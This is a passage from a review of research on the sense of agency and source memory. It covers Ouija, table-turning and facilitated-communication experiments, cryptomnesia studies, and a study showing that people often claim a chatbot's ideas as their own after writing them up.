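| Nothing | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| The instruction, when the helper heard it | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| The instruction, 3 seconds before the helper | – | – | 2.55 |
| The instruction, 3 seconds after the helper | – | – | 1.71 |
| A different instruction | – | 1.77 | – |

Hearing the right instruction in time increased people's feeling of control, but hearing the wrong instruction, or the right one too late, did not. This is the pattern expected if people use consistency and priority as cues. The third experiment is less convincing than the other two. Its analysis combined four groups that heard the instructions in time, two of which also moved their own hands, and found a clear advantage over the groups without a preview. But the group that simply repeated the earlier procedure scored only 0.2 points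 higher than the group that heard nothing.

In their second experiment, Wegner and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the session. Skin conductance rose in all groups at the first snap, but at the second it rose only in participants who had heard matching instructions. These participants may have come to empathise with the hands, though the size of the reaction did not correlate with how much control they reported.

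All the ratings were low. Wegner and colleagues write that participants surely knew they could not control another person's arms and answered "as if" they could. The experiments show that a preview can produce a faint feeling of control even in people who know they have none, but not that a preview alone makes people believe they acted.

### When people are told that control is shared

Hughes and Gooding (2025), in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*, tried instead to make people feel less control than they had. A participant and an experimenter sat facing each other with a Ouija-style pointer, or planchette, hidden from view between them. Moving it shifted a pattern of light and dark circles on a screen. After seven seconds, a tone sounded if a light area was at the centre, but not if a dark area was. The participant then rated from 1 to 5 how far they, rather than their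 partner, had been responsible for the outcome.

In some blocks of trials the participant moved the planchette alone, and in others the participant held it passively while the experimenter moved it. In the remaining blocks, the experimenters told participants that control was shared. But on half of those trials the experimenter only nudged the planchette slightly and let go three seconds before the end, and on the other half the experimenter never touched it.

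When the experimenter never touched the planchette, the 46 people in the analysis rated their responsibility about as high as when they knew they were alone, so Hughes and Gooding conclude that the deception had failed. But participants who had felt the nudges took less responsibility for the outcome, even though they had full control during the last three seconds. Some earlier studies found that a partner with very little influence could lower a person's sense of agency, but those studies involved winning or losing money.

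It seems, then, that telling people about another possible author may have little effect when what they feel in their hands suggests otherwise. A writer using a language model doesn't get this kind of bodily evidence, because she feels the keys under her fingers whether the idea is hers or the model's. She has to rely on what she sees and remembers.

Hughes and Gooding also recorded participants' electrical brain activity. The brain's early response to a sound, about a tenth of a second after it begins, is often weaker when people cause the sound themselves, and researchers usually attribute this to motor prediction. In this experiment, the early response was about the same whether or not participants controlled the planchette, although their ratings differed greatly. Hughes and Gooding take this as evidence against a role for motor prediction in judgements of agency. But the early response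 may just be a poor measure of agency, particularly as a visual countdown made the sound equally predictable in every condition.

### Combining the two accounts

*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) points out that inference after the event has trouble explaining the effects of prediction errors and bodily feedback, while the comparator model has trouble explaining the influence of beliefs. Many researchers therefore combine the two accounts. Braun and colleagues describe a distinction between a feeling of agency, which is immediate and depends largely on movement, and a judgement of agency, which also draws on background knowledge. For example, someone may judge that she knocked over a glass simply because nobody else was in the room.

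One version weights each cue by its reliability. If a cue's estimates have variance σ², its weight is proportional to 1/σ². Suppose 100 means "I did it" and 0 means "someone else did". Feedback from a person's muscles gives an estimate of 90, with a variance of 100, and the circumstances give an estimate of 50, with a variance of 300. The weights are then three-quarters and one-quarter, and the combined estimate is 80. If the muscle feedback becomes much noisier, with a variance of 900, the weights swap and the combined estimate falls to 60.

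These numbers are only an illustration, and the theory doesn't specify how many cues there are, which makes it hard to refute. Still, it suggests why people may so often misjudge who thought of a phrase. Muscle feedback is almost no help with that question, so they rely almost entirely on circumstances and memory.

### Measuring agency without asking

Ratings can be unreliable because people may guess what the experimenter wants or interpret the question in their own way. Many researchers have therefore used an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a button, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates the time between them. Early studies found that people tended to underestimate this interval when they pressed the button voluntarily, but not when something else moved their finger. Researchers inferred that a greater underestimate meant a stronger sense of agency.

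However, binding also occurs without any intention. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) reports a virtual-reality experiment that matched what participants saw and when they saw it. Binding was equally strong with and without an intentional action. This suggests that people perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are, whether or not they caused the effect themselves. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) takes this view and adds that when studies do find an effect of intention, it is rather small. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments had not separated intention from other possible causes of binding.

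Binding also doesn't reliably match how much agency people report feeling. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024), binding scores did not correlate with questionnaire scores for sense of agency, either in patients or in the comparison group. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding tracked felt agency when people acted with a human partner, but not when the partner was a computer. Binding would therefore be a particularly doubtful measure of how much control someone feels when writing with a language model.

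### How computer assistance changes felt control

Psychologists have studied shared control between people and machines most closely in aviation. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) reports that participants in a flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues felt less agency as the system took over more of the task. The 2023 study found that felt control also changes with how reliable the assistance is. In *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues (2022) describe the issue as the difference between feeling "I did that" and "the system did that".

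Designers can make users feel more in control without giving them more control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022) found that people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their actions in ways unrelated to the task. The study did not involve writing, but a writing tool that reacts to every click might likewise make users feel more in charge of the text than they are.

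*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes two findings that may matter more for writing. In one experiment, people felt the most agency when they had many options, less when they had a few, and the least when they had only one. In another, people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Prompting a model resembles giving an order, so it may weaken people's sense of having produced the result. Choosing among five suggested sentences may strengthen that sense, even though the model wrote all five.

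## Why do facilitators and Ouija players miss their own part?

A facilitator thinks of a word, her hand moves, and the word appears on the screen. If people infer agency from such cues, she should feel that she wrote it. Facilitators generally did not feel this, and Ouija players report much the same experience. Scientists were already trying to explain such experiences in the 1850s, when tables and pendulums that seemed to move by themselves were popular entertainment.

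### Pendulums and turning tables

The British physiologist William Carpenter addressed the problem in *On the influence of suggestion in modifying and directing muscular movement*, a lecture that the Royal Institution published in 1852. He coined the term ideomotor action for small movements that come from an idea or expectation and that the person doesn't feel they intended. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* paraphrases him as saying that the muscles obey whichever idea is dominant while the will is inactive.

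The simplest demonstration is a weight on a string. Someone who holds it and expects it to swing will usually set it swinging, even when told to keep it still. According to *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience*, the eyes guide small muscle contractions that the person doesn't experience as voluntary. The string turns these contractions into a swing that seems far too large to have come from a hand that felt still.

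In table-turning, people sat with their hands on a table and waited for it to rotate. Some attributed the movement to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. In *Faraday to the Editor of the Times* (1853), the physicist Michael Faraday described how he had tested whether the sitters were pushing the table without knowing it.

Faraday first tied together sandpaper, glass, clay, tinfoil, cardboard, wood and other materials and put the bundle under a sitter's hands. The table still turned, so nobody could later object that an apparatus built from these materials had blocked the mysterious force. He then built a lever that would show whether the table moved the hands or the hands moved the table.

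The lever pivoted on a point fixed to the table. Its short arm was attached to a sliding piece of cardboard under the sitter's hands, and its long arm served as a pointer. Suppose the sitter wanted the table to go left. If the table moved first, it would carry the pivot left, and the pointer would swing left. If the hands moved first, they would drag the cardboard and the short arm left, and the pointer would swing right.

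The pointer stayed steady when sitters could see it but wavered when they looked away or Faraday hid it, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Even when the table didn't move, their hands exerted a net force in the direction they wanted it to go. Faraday thought this force grew as the long wait left their fingers stiff and numb, until it was enough to shift the table.

Faraday answered the possible objection that the cardboard had moved first and dragged the table and the sitter along. He said he could replace the cardboard with thin paper, or in principle with the skin of the fingertips. If the objection were right, a person holding their bare fingers in the air should also be pulled around the room.

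Once the sitters saw that the pointer correctly showed which way they were pressing, the table stopped turning, even though they kept trying until they were exhausted. Faraday's letter doesn't give the number of sitters or trials. Facilitators never had feedback like the pointer's. In FC, the letters on the screen look the same whoever pushed the finger.

### Forty students learn to facilitate

Real facilitators had trained for the work, knew their clients and badly wanted the method to succeed, and their mistake may have depended on this commitment. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) tested whether people without that history would make the same mistake. One of the researchers was Howard Shane, who had tested the girl in the 1992 abuse case.

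Researchers used a commercial training video to teach 40 college students facilitated communication. Each student then facilitated an accomplice of the researchers, a woman they described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. All 40 students produced responses that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her with everything. The researchers had also given the students information, most of which the woman didn't know, and 89% of the students produced responses that matched it.

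So people can make the error without long experience or attachment to a particular client. Telling students about the controversy over FC didn't affect their responses.

Burgess and colleagues concluded that FC is a kind of automatic writing, and that more people can produce automatic writing than psychologists had thought. They inferred an ideomotor cause because students who responded more in FC also tended to respond more in a pendulum task. This correlation fits Carpenter's theory, but it would also be expected if some students were more willing to go along with an experimenter's suggestions.

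### Trying to answer at random

Wegner and colleagues argued that earlier explanations had treated two steps as one. The steps are action production, in which the facilitator uses her own knowledge to choose a key, and action projection, in which she credits the choice to the client. The first can happen without the second. For example, someone who orders dinner for a friend may use what he knows of her tastes and remain aware that he made the choice.

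Their first two experiments concerned production alone. Facilitators are supposed to keep their own knowledge out of the typing, so the researchers tested whether people can do that when nobody else is involved. In the first, 64 Harvard students sat at a keyboard with the monitor off, listened to yes/no questions, and answered each by pressing a key. They were told to answer as randomly as possible. Twenty of the questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat.

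Random answers would be right about half the time. The students got 54% of the hard questions right, but 82% of the easy ones. They partly realized what was happening, as they estimated that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly, close to the actual 74%. Travellers waiting for trains at a Boston station did much the same, getting 90% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones right.

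Many of these people may not really have been trying to ignore the answers. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so someone who answered every question correctly could produce an irregular list that looked random. Dunham and Mansfield, in *Can we ignore our own knowledge?*, found a hint of this when they repeated the experiment with separate groups for easy and hard questions. They had students write down the instructions in their own words and dropped nine who had misunderstood them. Scores averaged 82.5% on easy questions and 46.8% on hard ones. The easy scores fell into two clusters, with most students getting nearly everything right, which suggests that people were using different strategies.

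Wegner and colleagues tried to rule out misunderstanding by giving another 16 people a fuller explanation, with a five-minute discussion about random choice and an instruction to flip a coin in their heads for each question. The score on easy questions fell to 64%, still clearly above the 48% on hard ones. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from people misunderstanding what "random" meant, but knowledge still affected answers even after people had been told exactly what to do.

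In the second experiment, the researchers offered some of the 60 participants a chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. The prize had no significant effect on how often they were right, but it affected how well they thought they had done. Those offered the prize guessed that they had got 52% right, when they had got 64%. The others guessed 57% and had got 60%. This suggests that a facilitator who tries hard not to influence the typing could become more confident that she hasn't, without influencing it any less.

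Hurrying people made no significant difference overall, but answers given in less than a second were close to random, perhaps because the correct answer hadn't yet come to mind. Facilitated communication is slower, and a facilitator usually has plenty of time to think of the next word.

### Crediting a partner who heard nothing

The other three experiments added a partner. In the third, each of 19 students rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and the partner placed two fingers on top of the student's. The experimenter said that FC worked and that both people would hear the same questions through headphones. The partner was to think of each answer without pressing, and the student was to sense the tiny movements of the partner's fingers and press the key the partner wanted.

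The partner was an accomplice who heard only question numbers and the words "Answer please", so any knowledge in the answers had to come from the student. Students got 87% of the easy questions right. When asked who had influenced the answers, they attributed an average of about 36% of the influence to the partner. Nobody attributed less than 5% to the partner, and six of the 19 students attributed more than half.

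The fourth experiment tested whether belief in FC causes projection. The researchers cut two films from the same television documentary. The 16-minute film presented FC as a widely accepted innovation, and the 19-minute film described the studies that had disproved it. Sixty-six students each watched one film and then did the finger-reading task.

Belief in FC affected how much influence students attributed to their partner. Those who saw the supportive film attributed 41% to the partner, and those who saw the debunking film attributed 24%. The film made no significant difference to how many questions they got right.

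In the fifth experiment, 31 of the 70 students did the usual finger-reading task. The other 39 sat near a partner who was facing away and tried to sense the answers by empathy alone, without touch.

| Experiment and condition | Easy questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 3: fingers touching | 87% | 36% |
| 4: supportive film | 82% (both films combined) | 41% |
| 4: debunking film | 82% (both films combined) | 24% |
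| 5: fingers touching | 92% | 43% |
| 5: no touch | 94% | 32% |

The difference between touch and no touch in the last column narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that touch increases projection. The 32% without touch matters more, because it means people can mistake their own answers for another person's even when they keep their hands off that person, as letterboard instructors typically do.

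Wegner and colleagues concluded that production and projection are separate processes. In all three experiments, students who answered more easy questions correctly were no more likely to credit their partner. This is modest support, because most students answered nearly all the easy questions correctly, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little. The film is better evidence because it changed one measure but not the other.

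The percentages may include some sensible judgements along with the mistakes. In the third and fourth experiments, half of the 50 questions were about the partner's life, such as whether the partner was a vegetarian, and students rated the partner's influence for all the questions together. A student who guessed "yes" from the look of her partner's clothes could reasonably say that the partner had influenced the answer.

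The students' reports of what they felt are harder to explain away. Those who had seen the supportive film agreed more strongly that they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded, averaging 4.8 on a nine-point scale against 3.6 for the others. They also felt less in control of the answers. Yet the partners in both groups had no questions to respond to. Julie Hunt made a similar report when she said she was certain that her students were pressing towards the letters, and expectation alone can apparently produce such reports.

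### Why debunking only partly worked

Students who watched the debunking film still attributed 24% of the influence to someone who had none. After the film, the experimenter told them that FC didn't work with people who had profound developmental disabilities, but that the researchers suspected it might work with people without such disabilities. Students could therefore accept everything in the film and still think their own session was different, so their answers don't necessarily show stubbornness.

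Practising facilitators seem to reason in a similar way. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an article on a website that opposes FC, observes that proponents sometimes admit that facilitators influence messages, but almost always mean other facilitators. Facilitators who think this way can easily accept a general warning about influence without applying it to themselves.

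Faraday's pointer kept sitters from missing their own part by showing them what their hands were doing at that moment. A blind authorship test can also show a facilitator their part, but only afterwards. ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* reports that Janyce Boynton, the facilitator in the 1992 abuse case, began to suspect herself during such testing. When she was asked to help the girl name an object that only the girl had seen, she realized she had no idea what to type. Boynton later urged other facilitators to get tested.

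Personal evidence doesn't persuade everyone, though. In 1904 a German trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to answer questions by tapping its hoof. Investigators found that the horse was responding to von Osten, who leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when the horse reached the right number. According to Wegner and colleagues, von Osten went on denying his influence even after the investigators explained it to him. Faraday's sitters gave in more easily, perhaps because they could watch their own movements, while von Osten had heard his explained.

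### How the belief feeds itself

Facilitators usually have priority and consistency, two of the three cues to agency. Wegner and colleagues argue that they lack the third, exclusivity, because the client's hand is on the keyboard too. A facilitator who believes that the client can type has another plausible author for every word, and her own thoughts seem to accompany the typing rather than cause it.

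A facilitator could in principle notice her own part from the sensations in her muscles, but people are poor at judging their own force. In a 2003 experiment by Shergill and colleagues, pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's hands, each trying to match the force they had just felt. The force rose quickly, apparently because people feel their own push as weaker than an equal push from someone else. A facilitator who shares a movement with a client would tend to underestimate her part for the same reason.

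Wegner and colleagues list several ordinary ways of describing one's own actions that make it easy to credit them to someone else. A parent "helps" a child put on mittens, thinks the child can do it, and is surprised the next day when the child can't. Facilitators say they sometimes type the first letters of a word to get the client started, or finish a word once they can tell what it will be. They know they do this, but think of it as helping with the client's sentence.

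The messages then give the facilitator new reasons to believe that the client is writing them. Students in the finger-reading experiments never found out which answers were right, whereas a facilitator sees whole sentences appear. In The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016), Boynton described being drawn into what she called "a circle." She felt that she was the only person the girl trusted, became protective, and began to think the girl might have been abused. When the typing seemed to confirm it, she was horrified. This may be why facilitators credited their clients much more fully than Wegner's students credited their partners.

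### Where Ouija players look

The finger-reading task only required people to choose between two keys. Ouija players have to move through a series of letters, and they sometimes produce a word they say they didn't expect. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) asked how people could produce a word together without being able to predict it.

Researchers recruited 40 people in pairs at a Ouija conference in the United States and fitted them with eye-trackers. Most were experienced players, and 28 owned a board. Each pair used the board as they normally would for about ten minutes, asking whatever they liked. In a separate task, they deliberately moved the planchette to spell "Baltimore". Two coders reviewed the recordings and counted a letter as predicted if a player looked at it before the planchette reached it.

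Players were about 38% less likely to predict a letter in normal play than when spelling on purpose. Part of the reason was that 76 of the board's 143 usable answers made no sense, such as "STACW" in reply to a question about where a spirit had died. When the researchers counted only meaningful answers, such as "HENRY" for a first name, players were still about 21% less likely to predict each letter.

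Andersen and colleagues take this as support for the comparator model, in which people feel less agency when they can't predict the result of their action. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because players knew in advance that they would spell "Baltimore", while nobody had told them to spell "Henry". We would expect them to look ahead less often for an unknown word, regardless of who they felt was moving the planchette. The study also didn't measure whether players felt less agency over the letters they failed to predict.

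More revealingly, in meaningful answers the chance that a player would look at the next letter rose by roughly 5% with each letter of a word. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the first letters are more or less random and that players then impose order on them. If someone asks for a name and the planchette drifts to H, several names are possible. Once it has reached H, E and N, "Henry" is an obvious guess, and a slight push from either player can move the planchette to R. Neither player has to choose the name at the start, so both can be honestly surprised by it.

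Pairs also anticipated letters better than individuals did. In meaningful answers, at least one of the two players looked at the coming letter about as often as a single player did when spelling deliberately. This shows that at least one player usually had the information needed to guide the planchette. It doesn't show that the players were combining their predictions, because two people will catch more letters than one even if they ignore each other. If each independently looks ahead half the time, at least one will do so three-quarters of the time.

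Players' beliefs about the board were again related to what they felt. Those who thought it could contact spirits tended to say that the planchette had moved by itself and neither player had pushed it. Those who thought the players' own minds were responsible tended to say that the other player had pushed it and, to a lesser degree, that they had pushed it themselves. Even players with a correct theory of the Ouija board seem to have lacked an accurate sense of their own share. The study measured these beliefs only after the session, so the experience may have shaped the beliefs as well as being shaped by them.

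Andersen told ScienceNordic about a more extreme case from another experiment. A blindfolded player used the board with a partner who, unknown to the player, wasn't touching the planchette. The player moved it around easily and afterwards reported having felt the partner move it.

### Can small movements write long messages?

Many accounts of FC still call it an ideomotor effect. Saloviita and colleagues cite *Clever Hands* for that explanation, but in that paper Wegner and colleagues argue against it. They write that ideomotor movements tend to be small and seldom explain long actions with many steps. They also reject two other special mechanisms. Dissociation, in which part of the mind acts outside awareness, is supposed to affect only a small minority, but all 40 of Burgess's students produced messages. Ironic effects, in which people do what they are trying not to do, are usually brief.

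Wegner and colleagues propose instead that facilitators type in much the same way as anyone else but wrongly infer who is acting. On this view, that inference is separate from the typing, so no special kind of action is needed to explain a long message.

A defender of the ideomotor account can reply that a long message is made of short movements. A facilitator who expects the next letter to be T needs only a small push to reach it, and can then do the same for the letter after that. Emiko Kezuka's 1997 experiments show how little force might be involved. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* reports that Kezuka linked the fingers of facilitators and clients with rods or ribbons and measured the pressure between them. Facilitators tensed when the client's finger moved away from the right letter and relaxed when the finger was over it. With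 practice, clients learned to press when the tension eased.

Kezuka's results would also explain why some facilitators were so sure of what they felt. A client who has learned this signal does press the key. The facilitator feels a real movement that she didn't make, and misses the slight change in her own grip that cued the client to make it.

Small pushes could therefore carry a long message to the keyboard, but they don't explain how anyone composes it. Someone has to decide what to say, keep track of the grammar, and remember what came before. The Ouija study suggests that people can partly do this by starting at random and completing whatever turns up. That can't fully explain FC, because in the blind tests the facilitator's information often shaped the answer from the start. When Finnish facilitators had seen only the word "sleeps", the pairs typed sentences about someone sleeping.

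Facilitators' own accounts also include larger, conscious actions. The second part of *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* quotes a mother from a 1993 documentary, who admitted taking her daughter's hand to teach her to type "Dad". One day, when the father was out, the letters IMSNOS were spelled out on the girl's board. The mother read this as "I miss nose", because the father made the girl laugh by wiggling his nose, and concluded that her daughter had invented her own word for him. Whoever chose the letters, the mother consciously supplied most of their meaning when she read them.

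Genae Hall suggested in 1993 that a facilitator may act as both speaker and listener in this way. The facilitator has to support the client's hand, pull it back after each letter, correct obvious errors and keep up a rhythm, all at once. She may be too busy to notice that she is composing the words, and she doesn't check them as she would check her own. They can then sound to her unlike anything she would say, which seems to confirm that they came from the client.

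The ordinary-action account therefore explains long messages better, and small unnoticed movements help explain how some of them are typed. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because psychologists no longer use "ideomotor" only in Carpenter's sense. *Hierarchy of Idea-Guided Action and Perception-Guided Movement* notes that William James and others later made the ideomotor principle a general theory of voluntary action, in which people move by thinking of the result they want. In this broader sense, a facilitator typing a paragraph and a novelist writing one are both performing ideomotor actions, so the term doesn't explain why only the facilitator thinks someone else is writing.

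James Todd, a psychologist who has studied FC for decades, told ScienceNordic that he would love to see a study like Andersen's done with facilitators. Such a study could help separate the two explanations. If facilitators compose messages in the ordinary way, they should look ahead to the next letter from the start of a word, as the Ouija players did with "Baltimore". If they mostly complete words that began by chance, they should predict the first letters poorly and improve as the word goes on.

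## Do people remember which ideas came from an AI model?

Unlike the facilitators, the town planner made her mistake from memory, a week after the chatbot gave her the idea. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1980s in people who think up ideas together, and a few researchers have recently tested for it in people who work with a language model.

### How people work out where an idea came from

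People can remember an idea well without remembering where they got it. For example, someone may recognise a joke at once but have no idea who told it to her. Psychologists distinguish memory for the thing itself from memory for where it came from, which they call source memory.

The main theory of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. As Zindulka and colleagues describe it, people infer where an idea came from using what else they remember about it, such as sights and sounds, the time and place, their feelings, and the mental work they did. The planner will probably credit the chatbot if she remembers the look of the chat window, and herself if she remembers puzzling over what a flood does to a road. If she remembers nothing that distinctive, she may rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. Gingerich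 and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, reviewed two decades of research on cryptomnesia and found the framework to be the most plausible explanation.

Effort can also mislead people about who solved a problem. Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, had 26 Harvard students take turns with a partner at solving anagrams such as OLCKC. Each anagram stayed on the screen for four seconds before the solution appeared. A red dot signaled when the students should squeeze a handgrip. When they had squeezed during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared, they later claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams. With other patterns of squeezing, they claimed between 2.8% and 6.2%.

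Preston and Wegner explain that thinking usually feels hard until the answer arrives and then feels easy, so the students took the same sequence as a sign that they had found the answer themselves. The effect also appeared when the effort came from a hard-to-read font, and it shrank when students paid attention to the source of the effort. Someone who struggles with a problem and then asks a chatbot goes through a similar sequence, although the experiments used only anagrams.

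### Claiming other people's ideas

In the 1970s a court found that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" had copied the melody of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". According to SMU's *You, An Idea Thief?*, the judge ruled that Harrison had copied it subconsciously, and Harrison later wrote that he hadn't been aware of the similarity. But anyone accused of copying has a reason to say they didn't realize it. To study this kind of unconscious copying, called cryptomnesia, psychologists needed a record of who had said what, and people with nothing to gain from lying.

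Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the standard method in 1989. People in groups of four took turns naming things in a category, such as sports or musical instruments, until each had given four answers in each of four categories. They then wrote down the answers they had given, and afterward added four new ones per category. SMU reports that 75% claimed at least one answer that another member had given. When adding new answers, 71% gave one that another member had already said, while only 8% repeated one of their own.

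The 75% figure makes the error seem more common than it was, because each person had 16 chances to make it. Preston and Wegner put the usual rate with this method at 3% to 9%. At 8% per answer, about 74% of people would make the error at least once. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that Brown and Murphy required people to fill in every blank, so some may also have written down answers they doubted were theirs.

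People made more of these errors when they wrote their answers than when they spoke them, according to a book on the psychology of writing quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014). People also made these errors with computers long before chatbots. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" finding words hidden in puzzles. They claimed the computer's words as their own considerably more often than Brown and Murphy's participants had claimed each other's, but the task was different, so the computer may not have been the reason.

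Most of these experiments asked people to recall only their own ideas, so they could detect people claiming a partner's ideas but not the reverse. Hollins and colleagues also asked people to recall their partner's ideas. People listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's ideas as their own, so memory errors don't always favor the person who makes them.

### What happens when people improve an idea

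The planner remembered the chatbot's idea and also wrote several lines about it, which probably made her more likely to claim it. In experiments at the University of Plymouth, Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect found that people who improve someone else's idea are much more likely to remember it as their own.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked students in groups of four to think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then took some of the group's ideas and wrote three improvements to each, imagined others, and didn't see the rest again. A week later, they tried to list the ideas they had come up with themselves and were told not to guess. Of the listed ideas that they had neither improved nor imagined, 15.6% belonged to someone else, compared with about 36% of the improved ones. In a second experiment, about improving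 student life and the city centre, the share rose from 26.8% to about 41%. Imagining an idea did not increase false claims in either experiment.

These percentages describe what the students wrote down, rather than what share of other people's ideas they claimed. In the first experiment, each student improved 24 ideas by other people, in two sets of 12, and claimed an average of about 1.4 from each set, or 11%. They claimed only about 2% of the ideas they had not improved.

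Stark and Perfect tested several explanations:

- **Richer ideas.** An improved idea has more detail, which might make it seem more like one's own. Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, had people imagine ideas that somebody else had already improved. This didn't increase false claims.
- **Better ideas.** People might claim an idea because they think it is good. In another study, the researchers gave ideas arbitrary quality ratings from a supposed panel of judges. The number of improvements people made affected how often they claimed an idea as their own, but the ratings did not.
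- **Personal relevance.** Someone who improves a brick doorstop may picture it in her own home. In the 2012 experiments, however, students claimed ideas just as often after improving them for an older adult as after improving them for themselves.

Perfect and Stark conclude that improving an idea leads people to mistake it for their own. The work involves much the same thinking as coming up with an idea, so people later remember the thinking and take it as evidence that the idea was theirs. Offering people money to avoid false claims didn't remove the effect. Asking them directly about each idea's source, instead of having them list their own ideas, didn't remove it either, according to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*.

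In the Plymouth experiments, imagining an idea made it about as easy to recall as improving it did, but didn't make people more likely to falsely claim it as their own. This is evidence against another explanation sometimes offered for errors with AI, that a chatbot's fluent text feels self-generated because it is easy to process. Fluency may well affect how people judge wording, but the experiments suggest that what people do with an idea matters more than how easily they remember it when they judge whose idea it was.

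Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's, when nobody had improved the ideas. After they had improved the ideas, they claimed their partner's more often.

### Testing memory for AI-assisted ideas

Zindulka and colleagues studied these questions in co-writing. Their participants were 184 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant entered five ideas, of one to three words each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the problems and had no access to it for the other half.

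After entering all 40 ideas, the participants wrote a sentence explaining each one, again using the chatbot for half of them. For any given answer, a participant could therefore have used the chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. The planner's "resilient infrastructure" is modelled on the answer of one participant who used the chatbot for the idea but wrote the sentence alone.

About six days later, the participants saw 60 sentences, including 20 they had never worked on. They hadn't known there would be a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed it beforehand. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the text. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

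| Idea | Sentence | Right about idea | Confidence about idea | Right about sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

People did worst when the idea came from work with the chatbot but they had written the sentence themselves. In those cases, they said the idea was their own about 62% of the time. If they had forgotten and guessed evenly, they would have been wrong only half the time, so something biased them towards the wrong answer. The Plymouth experiments suggest it was the work of writing the sentence.

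People also mistakenly credited the AI with their own ideas 36% of the time when they had used the chatbot to write them up.

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower for an AI idea with a self-written sentence than for work done entirely alone. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they fell from about 12.2 (92.4 / 7.6) to about 0.61 (37.7 / 62.3). The 95% figure is easy to misread as the drop in accuracy, which fell from 92.4% to 37.7%, a drop of 55 percentage points, or about 59%.

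People recognised most of what they had worked on, from about 98% when they worked alone to 88% when they used the chatbot for both steps. They also wrongly remembered working on about 39% of the new sentences about familiar problems, even though the researchers had put distinctive invented names in these sentences, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp".

### Confidence is a poor guide

The experiment suggests that people's confidence is little help in judging whether they remember an idea's source correctly. Confidence about the source averaged 85.2 among people who had worked alone and 80.0 for AI ideas that people had written up themselves. Accuracy was 55 percentage points lower for those AI ideas, but confidence was only about 5 points lower on the rating scale.

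People were about 11 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong for work done entirely alone. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, the difference was less than one point and not statistically significant. In a separate analysis, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the sentences, where people were 5 to 11 points surer of correct answers than of wrong ones in all four combinations. At the end, the participants also estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. They overestimated by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on the ideas had done hardly any better than the others.

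### Separating memory from guessing

There were only two answers to choose from, so people could have guessed the source correctly without remembering it. Zindulka and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing. In this model, a person who recognises a solution recalls where the idea came from with probability 0.39 and otherwise guesses. A guess is "with AI" with probability 0.43 and "on my own" with probability 0.57.

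To claim an AI idea as her own, she must fail to recall the source and then guess wrongly. The probability is

(1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.43) = 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.35.

On average, then, people would claim about 35% of the AI ideas they recognised. By the same reasoning, they would credit the AI with 0.61 × 0.43, or about 26%, of their own ideas. They would identify the source of an AI idea correctly 65% of the time, but two-fifths of those correct answers would be guesses.

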